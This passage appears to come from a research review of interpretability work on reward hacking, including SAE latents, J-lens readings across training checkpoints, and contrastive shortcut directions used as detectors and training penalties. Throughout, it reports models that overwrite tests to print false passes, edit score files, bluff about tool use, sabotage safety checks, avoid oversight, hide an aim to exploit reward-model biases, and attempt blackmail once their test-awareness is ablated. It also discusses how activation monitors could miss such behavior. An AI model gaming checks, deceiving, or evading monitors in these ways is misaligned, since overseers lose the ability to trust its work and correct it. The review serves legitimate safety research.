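| Description of crimes | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Toxic persona | Did not rise | Rose | Rose |

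Training on hacks raised both the toxic persona latent and tool deception, but adding the latent to the original model does not make that model bluff about tools. The difference between 6.6% and 17.8% therefore probably has another source, and the deception latent is a reasonable candidate.

The main study's results suggest the same conclusion. In that study, Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with each of their ten misalignment latents and scored it on a broader set of behaviors, three of which resemble the deception tests. Plain GPT-4o avoided oversight only 1% of the time on this broader set, so the prompts are probably different and the numbers should not be compared directly with those above.

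| Latent added | Overall misalignment | Pretending to use tools | Avoiding oversight | Inventing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12% | 1% | 0% |
| Toxic persona | 57% | 6% | 31% | 16% |
| Sarcasm/satire | 38% | 33% | 40% | 81% |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 23% | 35% | 65% | 71% |
| First-person narrative | 6% | 22% | 35% | 33% |

The toxic persona latent halved the rate at which the model pretended to use tools, possibly because a villain who openly proposes crimes has little reason to fake a web search. The two sarcasm latents roughly tripled the rate, although one would not predict this from their names.

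The first-person narrative latent, in the last row, hardly made the model malicious, but it raised all three of the other scores. All ten latents raised the rates of avoiding oversight and inventing facts. Because so many directions have these effects, finding them with the deception latent is only weak evidence that the three behaviors share a cause specific to deceit. The researchers had selected the ten latents for causing misalignment, so these are not a neutral sample, but the hacking study reports no control with random directions or randomly chosen latents.

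On the broader set, the model trained on insecure code had an overall misalignment rate of 20% but pretended to use tools only 5% of the time, less than the original GPT-4o. The hacking GPT-4o, by contrast, showed no misalignment on the general prompts but more tool deception than its control. Both models had learned to write bad code, and the toxic persona latent was more active in both after training. If the two tool tests measure the same thing, that latent cannot fully explain how the effects of either kind of training spread.

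### Whether the latents drive the hacking

The steering results support only one of the three causal claims, that raising a feature is enough. Increasing activity in the deception latent makes the original GPT-4o more deceptive. Wang and colleagues report no experiment in which they suppressed any of the three latents in the hacking-trained model, so it is unknown whether the model's sabotage and bluffing depend on them, or how much of the increase from training passes through them.

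They also report no effect of the latents on hacking. All three tests concern wider misbehavior, so a latent that raises all three is shared among kinds of wider misbehavior but may not be shared with reward hacking. The results fit two accounts equally well. In one, a representation of deceit drives both the cheating and the lies. In the other, GPT-4o learned to cheat through many small changes to its weights, and the deception latent rose at the same time but affected only the other behaviors.

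The missing experiments would use models the researchers already had. One is to steer the original GPT-4o with the deception latent and run the programming evaluation. The control never cheated on it, so even a modest amount of cheating would be noticeable, provided that steering with random directions did not also cause it. Another is to subtract the latent from the hacking model and measure how often it tries to cheat and how it scores on the three tests. Because it tried to cheat only 12.4% of the time without this change, detecting a fall by half would take about 340 task attempts per condition.

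A third test would not need the model to generate anything. The researchers could measure how adding the deception latent changes the training loss on the 6,000 cheating answers and on the honest ones, as they did with the toxic persona latent and wrong advice. If the latent made only the cheating answers more probable, raising it would have directly reduced the loss during training, and a shared cause would be considerably more plausible. If it made no difference, the latent probably rose for some other reason.

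The search for latents covered only GPT-4o, so it gives no starting point for studying o3-mini. This gap matters because o3-mini hacked far more and learned to do so through reinforcement learning. There is some reason to expect its internals to differ from GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning on written hacks teaches a model to predict text by an author who cheats, and representing a deceitful character helps with that. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the grader, and a model could learn to pass it without representing anyone as deceitful. Both models became more deceptive, but they may have done so in different ways.

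### Hacking data in a model without safety training

GPT-4o's safety training may have hidden a broader effect, which could explain the zeros on the main test. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, a version that OpenAI trained to answer every request, with no training to refuse harmful ones. Before this fine-tuning, the model already scored 7.3% on the main test. About half of its misaligned answers recommended suicide to users who had asked an ordinary question about a problem in their lives. Most of the others were unprompted insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities.

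| Data used to fine-tune the helpful-only model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| None | 7.3% |
| Correct car or health advice | 0.1%, 0.0% |
| Correct code, two datasets | 6.0%, 9.4% |
| Reward hacks, two datasets | 15.7%, 15.8% |
| Ordinary human-written code, three datasets | 17.0% to 18.9% |
| Synthetic insecure code | 32.2% |
| Bad car or health advice | 62.6%, 61.1% |

Both sets of reward hacks roughly doubled the score, while correct code left it about the same. But the additional bad answers were mostly of kinds the model had already given. Bad advice and insecure code instead produced new kinds of misconduct, including talk of crime, control and hatred of humanity, much as they did in the ordinary GPT-4o. So the hacking data made existing faults more frequent but did not produce the broad pattern of misconduct, even with no safety training to prevent it.

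Cheating probably had little to do with the increase in the score. Ordinary code written by people, with no hacks in it, raised the score slightly more than the hacks did. Wang and colleagues group the two effects together and suggest a link to earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, but they did not investigate further. However, the hacks and the correct code were both synthetic, and the correct code had almost no effect, so something about the hacks must account for the difference. The cause may be their dishonesty, or that they are further from what the model would have written by itself.

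The researchers report no latents for these models. The result would fit the loss of a protective feature better than the growth of a malicious persona, because a new persona should produce new kinds of misconduct. The assistant persona latent is the obvious one to check, both here and in the ordinary hacking GPT-4o.

### The toxic persona latent as an early warning

Wang and colleagues consider the toxic persona latent's increased activation in the hacking GPT-4o suggestive evidence that the latent can give "early warning" that undesirable behavior is spreading. Its activation rose even though the main misalignment test, a set of 44 prompts, found no misalignment. Other tests then found deception and sabotage. For a developer relying on the 44 prompts, the increased activation would have been a reason to test further.

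A latent can serve as a warning sign even if it doesn't cause the misbehavior, so the lack of suppression experiments doesn't rule out this use. It does need to stay low in harmless models and rise in harmful ones, preferably before they do any harm. In the main study, the increase in the latent's activation perfectly separated models trained on wrong answers from those trained on correct ones, and its average activation on a single prompt was often enough to tell them apart. However, those models all started from GPT-4o, and most of their training data came from one pipeline. In the smaller Llama and Qwen models, persona features also rose after training on good medical advice, so the same threshold might produce false alarms elsewhere.

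The case for calling the warning early is weaker. In the main study, the latent's rise at low shares of bad data predicted the effect of training on more of the same data. The hacking experiment did not confirm that the signal in the hacking model predicts malice. The researchers did not train GPT-4o on more hacks to see whether open malice eventually appeared, and the o3-mini model scored zero despite hacking about 80% of the time.

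The latent did better as a sign of sabotage, but the model was already sabotaging when the researchers measured the latent. To learn which comes first, they would have to measure both at successive points in training. They tracked tool deception and sabotage through o3-mini's training but did not measure any latents in that analysis.

The latent's level in the hacking model lay between its levels in the secure models and the broadly misaligned ones, which complicates the choice of a detection threshold. A threshold high enough to flag only openly malicious models could miss a model that removes safety checks in 45.7% of test scenarios. A lower one would catch it, but the developer still wouldn't know which behavior to look for, and a search for villainous answers would find none. The deception latent might be more useful to monitor in hacking-trained models, since it can cause the behavior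 they show. The researchers did not report how well it separates hacking models from honest ones.

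## Tracking deception-related signals through the stages of training

Wang and colleagues measured latents in GPT-4o only after it had learned to cheat, so they could not tell when the latents had become more active. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared four stages in the training of an Anthropic model that learned to hack. Most of their paper is about how Anthropic's Claude models work through problems without writing anything down, and the hacking model is one of several test cases. Their main tool is the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which converts the activations at a middle layer into a ranked list of words.

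### From activations to words

A model's last layer is easy to read because the model multiplies its final activations by a fixed matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score makes a token more likely to come next. Multiplying a middle layer's activations by W_U works less well because the later layers have yet to transform them. The J-lens replaces those later layers with a single matrix that approximates their average effect.

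To calculate this matrix, the researchers start from a small change in the activations at layer ℓ on token t. They work out how much each entry of the final activations would change as a result, on that token and on every later token t′. These rates of change form a table called the Jacobian. In any one passage, the Jacobian partly reflects what the model happens to be doing with a concept there. To isolate the general tendency to put the concept into words, the researchers average over tokens and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

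J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over passages and all t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The norm step rescales the activations, as the model does before choosing a token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top-ranked words are the ones the activations would make the model more likely to use, now or later, on average across contexts.

For example, take the toy activations h = (2, 6) again, and suppose the rows of J are (1, 1) and (0, 0.5), so Jh = (8, 3). If the rows of W_U are (1, 0) for "fake" and (0, 1) for "code", then "fake" scores 8 and "code" scores 3, leaving out the rescaling. An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to h, so "fake" would score 2 and "code" would score 6, which reverses the order.

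Each word also has its own direction in the middle layer, which is the word's row of W_U J. For "fake" this direction is (1, 1), and h·(1, 1) = 8, the same score as before. Researchers can therefore steer with a word's direction or ablate it, as they would with any other feature.

An SAE latent and a J-lens direction can both represent a concept, but researchers have to name a latent from the passages that activate it. A J-lens direction comes from its average effect on the model's output, so it already has a name and needs no dictionary training. However, J-lens directions cover much less. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 are meaningfully active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The lens is also limited to concepts with a single-token name, so "blackmail" appears only as "black", and a type of character like GPT-4o's toxic persona might appear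 as scattered words or not at all.

The lists make sense only in layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Earlier layers give mostly noise, and the last few give the next word. Within that range, the listed words can affect what the model does. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" was near the top of the list, and when they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

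But some behavior doesn't depend on these directions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test where Claude read a Spanish passage while the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. Claude then named the language as French, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. So a word in the list can be accurate and affect some answers without causing the behavior of interest.

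### Four checkpoints of a hacking model

MacDiarmid's team first fine-tuned the hacking model on synthetic documents that describe specific ways to hack programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in Anthropic's production coding environments. The model learned to hack on a large fraction of tasks and also began to misbehave in broader ways that the training had never directly taught. Later safety training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made it behave well in chat-style evaluations, but the misalignment persisted in agentic coding tasks, in which the model acts over many steps.

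Gurnee and colleagues compared the model after each of these three stages with a baseline that had ordinary supervised training but neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning. They gave all four checkpoints the same 40 programming requests. In half of them, the user asked for a function for their own system and did not mention tests. In the other half, the user showed a test function and asked for code that would pass it.

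For each request, they counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" appeared among the top ten in the J-lens list, summed over the layers where the lists make sense. They took this count in three places:

- at the colon after "Assistant", before the model has written anything;
- at the word "I", after forcing the answer to begin with it;
- over the first 20 tokens of the model's own answer, as an average.

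One request was for a function that checks credit card numbers with the Luhn algorithm, a standard checksum. There was no test to cheat, and the wording gave no reason to expect deceit. At the word "I", the baseline's list contained "code", "request" and "prompt". Words such as "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "deliberately" dominated the lists from the other three checkpoints.

The pattern across all 40 requests was similar.

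| Checkpoint | Training added at this stage | Deception-related words at "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Almost none |
| After documents | Synthetic documents about hacks | Already substantial |
| After coding reinforcement learning | Practice in environments where the model learned to hack | Stronger |
| After safety training | RLHF | Weaker than in the previous stage, but still present |

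The words appeared for both kinds of request, so the signal does not require a visible test. None of the checkpoints showed any signal on prompts unrelated to programming.

The reading at "I" is the fairest comparison because every checkpoint has processed the same text up to that point. The difference between checkpoints must therefore come from training. This rules out the simplest version of the view that a feature only registers what the model is writing. The average over the first 20 tokens the model writes is a less fair comparison because each checkpoint writes different text.

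The signal was strongest at "I" and weaker in the average over 20 tokens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the disposition may be tied to the model's identity. Averaging would also dilute a signal concentrated on one or two tokens. The weaker figure is more relevant for monitoring because a deployed model will often begin its answer with another word.

### How much of the signal comes from learning to hack

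A substantial part of the signal was already present after training on the documents, before the model had received any reward for a hack. Comparing only the baseline with the model after coding reinforcement learning would wrongly attribute this part to hacking. Learning to hack can directly account for only the later increase, and perhaps not all of that, because the same stage also gave the model practice in programming and long tasks, which might have raised or lowered the signal. The missing control is a model trained on the same documents and then in the same environments with the exploits fixed.

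The part of the signal that came from the documents may reflect a learned association between programming and words for cheating. After a model reads many texts about cheating on programming tasks, a request for code may make words like "fake" and "trick" more likely, whether or not the model is going to deceive anyone. This would explain why the signal appears on harmless programming requests but not on other prompts. Training on documents that say the model never hacks, as Hu and colleagues did with Haiku, would test this explanation. If those documents made the words just as likely, the signal would reflect the subject of the documents rather than a disposition to deceive.

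The same paper also examined a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to believe that the reward models used in RLHF have certain biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and to exploit these biases while hiding that aim from users. At the start of the model's answers, the J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23. The baseline showed neither word on any prompt. This is good evidence that the lens can detect what a model learned in training. But the words also name the subject of the training, so the result does not show whether the model was pursuing the goal or had only learned about it.

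Another reason for caution is that MacDiarmid's team found no increase in misalignment after training on the documents alone, although *Shallow Beliefs* showed that such documents can change behavior in other models. If the team's finding applies to the checkpoint that Gurnee and colleagues examined, that checkpoint had a substantial deception signal without the wider misbehavior. The signal could still be an early stage of the misbehavior, which reinforcement learning later turned into action, or it could be a separate effect of the same documents.

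The absence of a signal outside programming is also hard to reconcile with a single cause of all the misbehavior. Gurnee and colleagues consider it consistent with misalignment specific to coding. That description fits the final checkpoint, which behaved well in chat, better than the checkpoint before safety training. The earlier checkpoint was already broadly misaligned, and safety training later improved the model's behavior in chat-style evaluations. Yet these words gave no sign of that broader misalignment on ordinary non-coding prompts. They might have appeared on prompts that gave the model more reason to deceive, but the ordinary programming requests on which they did appear gave it no particular reason either. In the hacking GPT-4o, by contrast, the toxic persona latent was raised on general prompts unrelated to code.

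It is hard to infer from these counts how much each stage of training contributed to the model's disposition. A word adds one to the count when it rises from eleventh place to tenth, but rising further to first adds nothing. Words with similar meanings also tend to have similar directions, so a single change can bring "fake", "fraud" and "trick" into the list together, and can affect several layers. A count of 20 therefore represents far fewer than 20 independent pieces of evidence. Even if the count doubled during reinforcement learning, that would not show that learning to hack contributed half of the underlying disposition.

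A word's rank depends on the matrix J as well as the activations. If researchers recalculate J for each checkpoint, a word can rise because training changed how the later layers use the same activations. Applying one checkpoint's matrix to all four would show how much the activations had changed. Because all four checkpoints come from a single line of training, the 40 requests can show how the signal varies between prompts, but not whether another training run would produce the same pattern.

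### Words that researchers removed

Gurnee and colleagues read the deception-related words in the hacking model but did not remove them. They interpret the words as representing deceptive intent, which is plausible, but reading the words does not show that hacking, sabotage or any other behavior depends on them.

Another experiment in the paper did include an intervention. It placed Sonnet 4.5, a regular production model, in a scenario where it works as an email assistant. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. While the model read the emails, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognized the scenario as staged.

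To see whether this recognition affected the model's behavior, the researchers chose 28 tokens related to tests and artificial situations, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". They ablated the directions for these tokens throughout the text, in the layers where the J-lens gives sensible lists. They then ran the model 30 times on each of six versions of the scenario.

| Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario | Without ablation | With ablation |
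|---|---|---|
| Stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

If the ablation had no effect and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the ablated half would be about 1 in 10,000. The evidence is somewhat weaker because the 180 runs share only six prompts. The comparison is also with the unaltered model, so ablating 28 unrelated directions would be a useful further control. Still, the example transcripts support the researchers' interpretation. The unaltered model typically begins by identifying the scenario as a test of its ethics, while the ablated model treats the shutdown as real. The ablated model still usually refuses to blackmail anyone, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

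This result shows that J-lens directions can affect serious misbehavior, but it concerns test-awareness in a model that was not specifically trained to hack. It also makes the hacking model's results harder to interpret, because "fake" is treated as a sign of deception in the four-checkpoint comparison and as a sign of test-awareness in the blackmail scenario. "Fake" also appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results and recognized them as an attempt to manipulate it. The word alone does not show whether the model is planning to fake something or has noticed that something is fake. "Secretly" and "deliberately" are better evidence of intent, though a model could also associate them with someone else's conduct.

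Ablating every word on the deception list could therefore have opposing effects on sabotage. It might reduce sabotage by removing a representation of deceit, but increase it by removing the model's recognition that the scenario is staged. Researchers could separate these effects by ablating "secretly" and "deliberately" without "fake", and by checking how often the model still identifies the scenario as a test.

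The paper also offers a good template for the missing experiment. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write short ethical reflections when someone interrupts a task and asks for them, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model must write a progress report as an agent that has failed to find a software bug and has planted one itself. In the other, the system prompt gives the model a professional role with a hidden instruction to deceive. After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" were more prominent in the J-lens lists. The researchers ablated such words in both the trained and the untrained model. Lower scores mean less dishonesty.

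| Test | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, words ablated | Trained, words ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the first test, ablation shrank the gap between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03, so the words accounted for most of the effect of training. On the second test, the gap shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Much of the rise in the trained model's score on the second test also occurred in the untrained model, so looking only at the trained model would overstate how specific the ablation was.

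The same design would suit the hacking model. Researchers could ablate the deception-related words both before and after coding reinforcement learning, and measure hacking and sabotage each time. They could also swap the earlier checkpoint's readings into the later one, as with a single feature but for all the words at once. Let V be a matrix whose columns are the directions for the chosen words, and V† its pseudoinverse, which finds the coordinates of a set of activations along them. If h_c stands for the activations of the checkpoint after the documents, on the same text, the swap is

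h → h + V V†(h_c − h)

If sabotage fell to its earlier level while hacking stayed high, the words would be responsible for the spread to sabotage but not for the hacking itself. A control trained in repaired environments would again be a better source for h_c.

It would also help to read the words during actual hacks. Gurnee and colleagues give one example from a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the score file directly, and "manipulation" appeared in the list as it typed the false values. This shows a representation related to deceit appearing during a hack, but it is a single selected transcript from a different model, and the researchers did not ablate anything.

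### Using the lens as a monitor

The J-lens takes little compute to run, and in the hacking model it revealed warning signs on requests where the visible behavior was unremarkable. The weaker signal after safety training is harder to interpret, because the training may have reduced the disposition to deceive or only its expression in words the lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behavior could become automatic after enough reinforcement and no longer pass through these directions, much as Claude continued in Spanish after the swap. A developer who saw the words fade during a long training run could therefore conclude that the model had improved when its hacks had only become automatic.

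Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that the lens's average includes very noisy gradients from some tokens. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a matrix for each group and learns to give the poor groups little weight. It found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens, but its output is still a list of separate words, which doesn't show who is deceiving whom.

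*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which can express such relations. One model turns the activations into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from it. The descriptions are easier to understand than a list of words, but Gurnee and colleagues caution that they can include claims with no basis in the activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) nevertheless considers improving and deploying activation monitors increasingly urgent, because newer models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

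## Measuring shortcut and deception concepts while a model learns to hack

In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) began with three concepts that might play a part in reward hacking: taking shortcuts, deception, and evaluation awareness (the awareness that something will check the output). They built a direction for each concept and measured all three throughout reinforcement learning. Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder or the J-lens instead get a long list of candidates and pick out the ones that seem to matter.

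### Directions from contrasting sentences

For each concept, Wu and Tang assembled 80 pairs of sentences that are similar in length and structure but differ in the concept. None of the sentences is about programming, so the direction can't just pick up coding vocabulary. In one shortcut pair, a metric rewards closing support tickets. The speaker in one sentence plans to close tickets without fixing anything, and the speaker in the other plans to fix the underlying problem. In one deception pair, one speaker hides their intentions and the other is open about theirs.

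The researchers ran 60 of the pairs through the model and recorded the activations at each sentence's last token, in layers 60% to 75% of the way through. If h⁺ᵢ comes from the sentence in pair i that expresses the concept and h⁻ᵢ from its partner, the direction is the average difference:

d = (1/N) Σᵢ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ), with N = 60

The subtraction removes what the two sentences share, such as their topic, and averaging the differences tends to cancel what is peculiar to one pair. For example, if two pairs give differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is d = (2, 0), which keeps only the part common to both pairs.

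They checked d on the other 20 pairs. The sentence that expresses the concept had a higher reading along d than its partner in all 20 pairs, for every concept and layer. This is an easy test because the 20 pairs resemble the 60 that produced the direction.

Training might also change what a direction means. To check this, Wu and Tang recalculated each direction in a model trained to hack and in a control, then compared it with the direction from the original model. The cosine similarity was at least 0.99 in every case, so readings from early and late in training are comparable. Directions may not be this stable in other settings. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work by Nabi in which GRPO rotated the direction used by a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations), although a refitted probe was just as accurate.

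### Three phases of hacking

Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini-instruct (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. An attempt earned 0.5 points if the code compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The hacking-trained models could overwrite the function that runs the tests, although the prompt never suggested doing so. The control models had the same training but couldn't overwrite that function.

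Both models went through the same phases, in each of five training runs.

1. For about ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but still included real checks, which their own programs then failed.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
3. After that they returned to rewriting the tests, but now replaced the checks with a line that prints a message such as "All tests passed."

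The return to hacking seems to depend on how rarely honest solutions earn reward. Phi kept solving easier problems honestly and never reached the third phase, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still reached it. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, both models returned to hacking sooner.

### How well each direction separates hacks

The average shortcut reading rose along with the hack rate in the hacking runs and stayed level throughout training in the control runs. The deception reading rose only modestly, and its values for hacks overlapped considerably with those for other attempts. The evaluation awareness reading rose moderately in Phi and hardly at all in Llama.

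Wu and Tang measured the separation with AUC, another name for AUROC. Here it is the share of comparisons between a hack and another attempt in which the hack scores higher:

AUC = (1 / (n₁n₀)) Σ φ(s₁ − s₀)

In the formula, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of hacks and other attempts, s₁ and s₀ are their scores, and φ is 1 if the hack's score is higher, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 if the hack's score is lower. Suppose two hacks score 3 and 5, and two other attempts score 1 and 4. The hack has the higher score in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. A score unrelated to hacking gives an AUC of about 0.5.

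Of the three directions, the shortcut direction separated hacks most clearly. Hacks had distinctly higher readings along it than other attempts, both correct and incorrect. The rise in the average reading during training adds little to this evidence, because the average would rise with the hack rate even if training never changed the reading for either kind of attempt. For example, if hacks always had a reading of 5 and other attempts always had a reading of 1, the average would be 1.4 when 10% of attempts were hacks and 4.6 when 90% were.

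Wu and Tang infer that these models represent hacking more as opportunistic shortcut-taking than as deliberate deceit. The sentences they chose may have favored this result. Their example shortcut pairs describe gaming a metric, an evaluator and a survey, which is reward hacking outside programming, while the deception pairs are mostly about hidden motives. A deception direction built from false claims that work was finished might have tracked hacking more closely.

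### What a detector may be reading

After a model replaces the tests with a print statement, the shortcut reading may reflect only the text it has just written, which is quite unlike an honest solution. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labeled 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B according to whether the final code and tests contained a shortcut. Their best detector that used only activations from when the model wrote its answer had an average AUC of 0.987 when it compared attempts at the same problem. A simple classifier that used 22 features of the finished files, and no activations, reached 0.985. A very high AUC is therefore possible without any information about the model's internals or motives.

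The detector that Wilhelm and colleagues built from SAE latents raises the same difficulty. They fine-tuned Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and trained SAEs with 8,000 latents on the last four layers. At each token, the detector compresses the latents' strengths into a shorter list of numbers and estimates the probability that the activations came from the hacking copy. It averages these estimates over tokens and layers, and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

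The table breaks down the detector's agreement with GPT-4o's judgments (F1 scores) by model and share of hacking data.

| Share of hacking data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

Qwen's lowest score is for the copy trained entirely on hacks, even though the classifier was trained on that copy's activations. Jiang and colleagues point out that the labels record which copy produced the activations, not whether the answer was a hack. Honest answers from the hacking copy were therefore labeled positive, and the classifier may have learned to flag them, which could explain the low score.

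The timing of the signal also varied across models when they reasoned in writing before answering. The estimate started high and then declined in Llama, while it rose toward the end in Qwen. In Falcon, the pattern depended on the share of hacking data. A monitor tuned to the start of one model's reasoning could therefore miss the signal in another. Wilhelm and colleagues did not change any latents to see whether hacking fell, so their detector does not identify a cause.

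Directions built from sentence pairs do not always detect hacks well either. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes experiments on Qwen3-4B with nearly the same loophole, in which the model can overwrite the function that runs the tests. The experimenter built directions from pairs of hacking and honest answers and scored them with a measure that heavily penalizes false alarms. In the residual stream, hand-written pairs gave a score of 0.37, while a direction fitted to the true labels scored 0.69. A placebo direction for vampires versus werewolves scored 0.26.

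That test used the first checkpoint that produced both hacks and honest solutions. Wu and Tang's training continued long after hacking had become dominant, when many of the hacks were probably near-copies of one another and easier to recognize. The two studies also used different measures, so their scores are not directly comparable.

The vampire direction had, surprisingly, matched the hacking direction in an earlier version of the Qwen3-4B experiment. The experimenter used each direction to confine what the model learned from suspected hacks to a removable part of the model. With that part removed, the hack rate was zero with either direction, compared with 32% without this technique. The hacks in that version came from another model, so any meaningful direction could separate the two models' outputs. Wu and Tang's models wrote their own hacks, so this particular problem does not affect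 their result.

### Suppressing and penalizing the shortcut direction

Wu and Tang also tried to reduce hacking by projecting the shortcut direction out of the activations while the model generated its training attempts. They removed only positive readings. With d rescaled to length 1, the operation is

h → h − max(0, h·d)d

In other runs they left the activations alone and used the shortcut reading to lower the reward. For each attempt, z is the number of standard deviations by which the reading exceeds the average for its group. The additive penalty subtracts αz from the reward r when z is positive. The multiplicative penalty applies

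r′ = r(1 − αS(z)), if z > 0

where S is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at z = 0 toward 1. The main experiments used α = 2.

In the next table, the hack rate comes from tests where the model could overwrite the checks. The coding scores are the share of problems it solved without that access. HumanEval is a standard set of programming problems that was not used in training.

| Training | Phi: hack rate | Phi: LeetCode | Phi: HumanEval | Llama: hack rate | Llama: LeetCode | Llama: HumanEval |
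|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write access, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% | 78.9% | 1.9% | 43.2% |
| Direction projected out | 72.3% | 6.1% | 60.9% | 53.4% | 3.0% | 44.5% |
| Additive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 58.9% | 47.8% | 3.0% | 43.2% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 65.2% | 15.1% | 5.1% | 47.6% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 61.2% | 23.6% | 4.3% | 45.1% |
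| No write access | 2.5% | 15.2% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% | 48.7% |

The multiplicative penalty worked best. It reduced hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% in one Qwen3 model and from 75.2% to 16.0% in another, and it preserved most of the skill that the models gained in honest training.

Arithmetic explains much of the difference between the penalties. A successful hack earns 3.5 points, and an honest failure that compiles earns 0.5. If z = 1, then S(z) is about 0.73, and the multiplicative penalty with α = 2 reduces the hack's reward to 3.5 × (1 − 1.46) = −1.6. The additive penalty reduces it to 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, so the hack still earns more than an honest failure. The same is true of the multiplicative penalty with α = 1, which leaves the hack about 0.94 points. Phi's hack rate in that setting was 84.0%.

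A penalty like this can succeed even if the shortcut direction has no influence on hacking. It only needs to identify hacks accurately, so that reinforcement learning stops rewarding them. The language-model judge did nearly as well. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a penalty based only on features of the finished files cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from more than 80% without a penalty to 1.2%.

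It is also unclear where Wu and Tang took the reading for their penalty. They describe it as coming from the last token of the prompt. But GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, which share a prompt, so the reading would be identical across the group, every z would be zero, and the penalty would have no effect. The readings that had an effect presumably came from the attempts themselves, so they could reflect hacking text.

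Projecting the direction out comes closer to a causal test, because it changes the activations that produce the attempt. It lowered the hack rate by about 28 percentage points in Phi and 25 in Llama. The comparison does not include projecting out an unrelated direction, so some of the drop could come from disturbing the model during training. Much of the hacking remained. The models may have learned to hack without the direction, or hacking may never have depended on it much. The first explanation would resemble the result in *BLOCK-EM*, where longer training apparently restored misalignment. Projecting the direction out of a model that has already learned to hack would help distinguish these explanations.

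### Signals that come before the hack

Researchers can keep a model's hacking text from affecting activation measurements by taking them before the model writes anything. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They showed every checkpoint the same programming problems and proposed solutions, asked about each solution, and recorded the activations just before the model replied. Because every checkpoint received the same text, any change in the measurements came from changes in the model.

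The researchers tracked three directions: one for judging whether a solution is correct, one for predicting whether the tests will accept it, and one for reasoning about how to exploit the tests. These became detectable at about steps 22, 43 and 96 respectively, while sustained hacking began at about step 164. The researchers calculated the directions at step 200 and applied them to earlier checkpoints, so early readings might be low partly because the directions fit the later model better.

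Projecting out all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than projecting out random directions or a direction associated with coding success. Accuracy on programming tasks without a grader fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. The intervention also increased ordinary failures and reduced the number of solutions that passed the flawed tests but were only partly correct. The directions thus seem to affect how the model works toward a grader in general, with cheating as one result.

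*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports further causal evidence, from before the models answer. Swapping prompt activations between models could transfer hacking to one model or reduce it in another. Neither model has written a hack at that point, so the swapped activations can't reflect one. But a whole set of activations is much less specific than a single direction, and may carry information about many things besides shortcuts.

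A direction can also strongly affect hacking even if it isn't an excellent detector. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) built a direction from short stories about everyday tasks going badly or well, with no examples of hacking. They tested it in Qwen3.6-27B on programming tasks with contradictory tests. The rise in the direction's reading before a hack separated cheating runs from others with an AUC of only 0.77. Subtracting the direction cut cheating on one task from 97% to 39%, while the model still identified the tests as impossible to satisfy.

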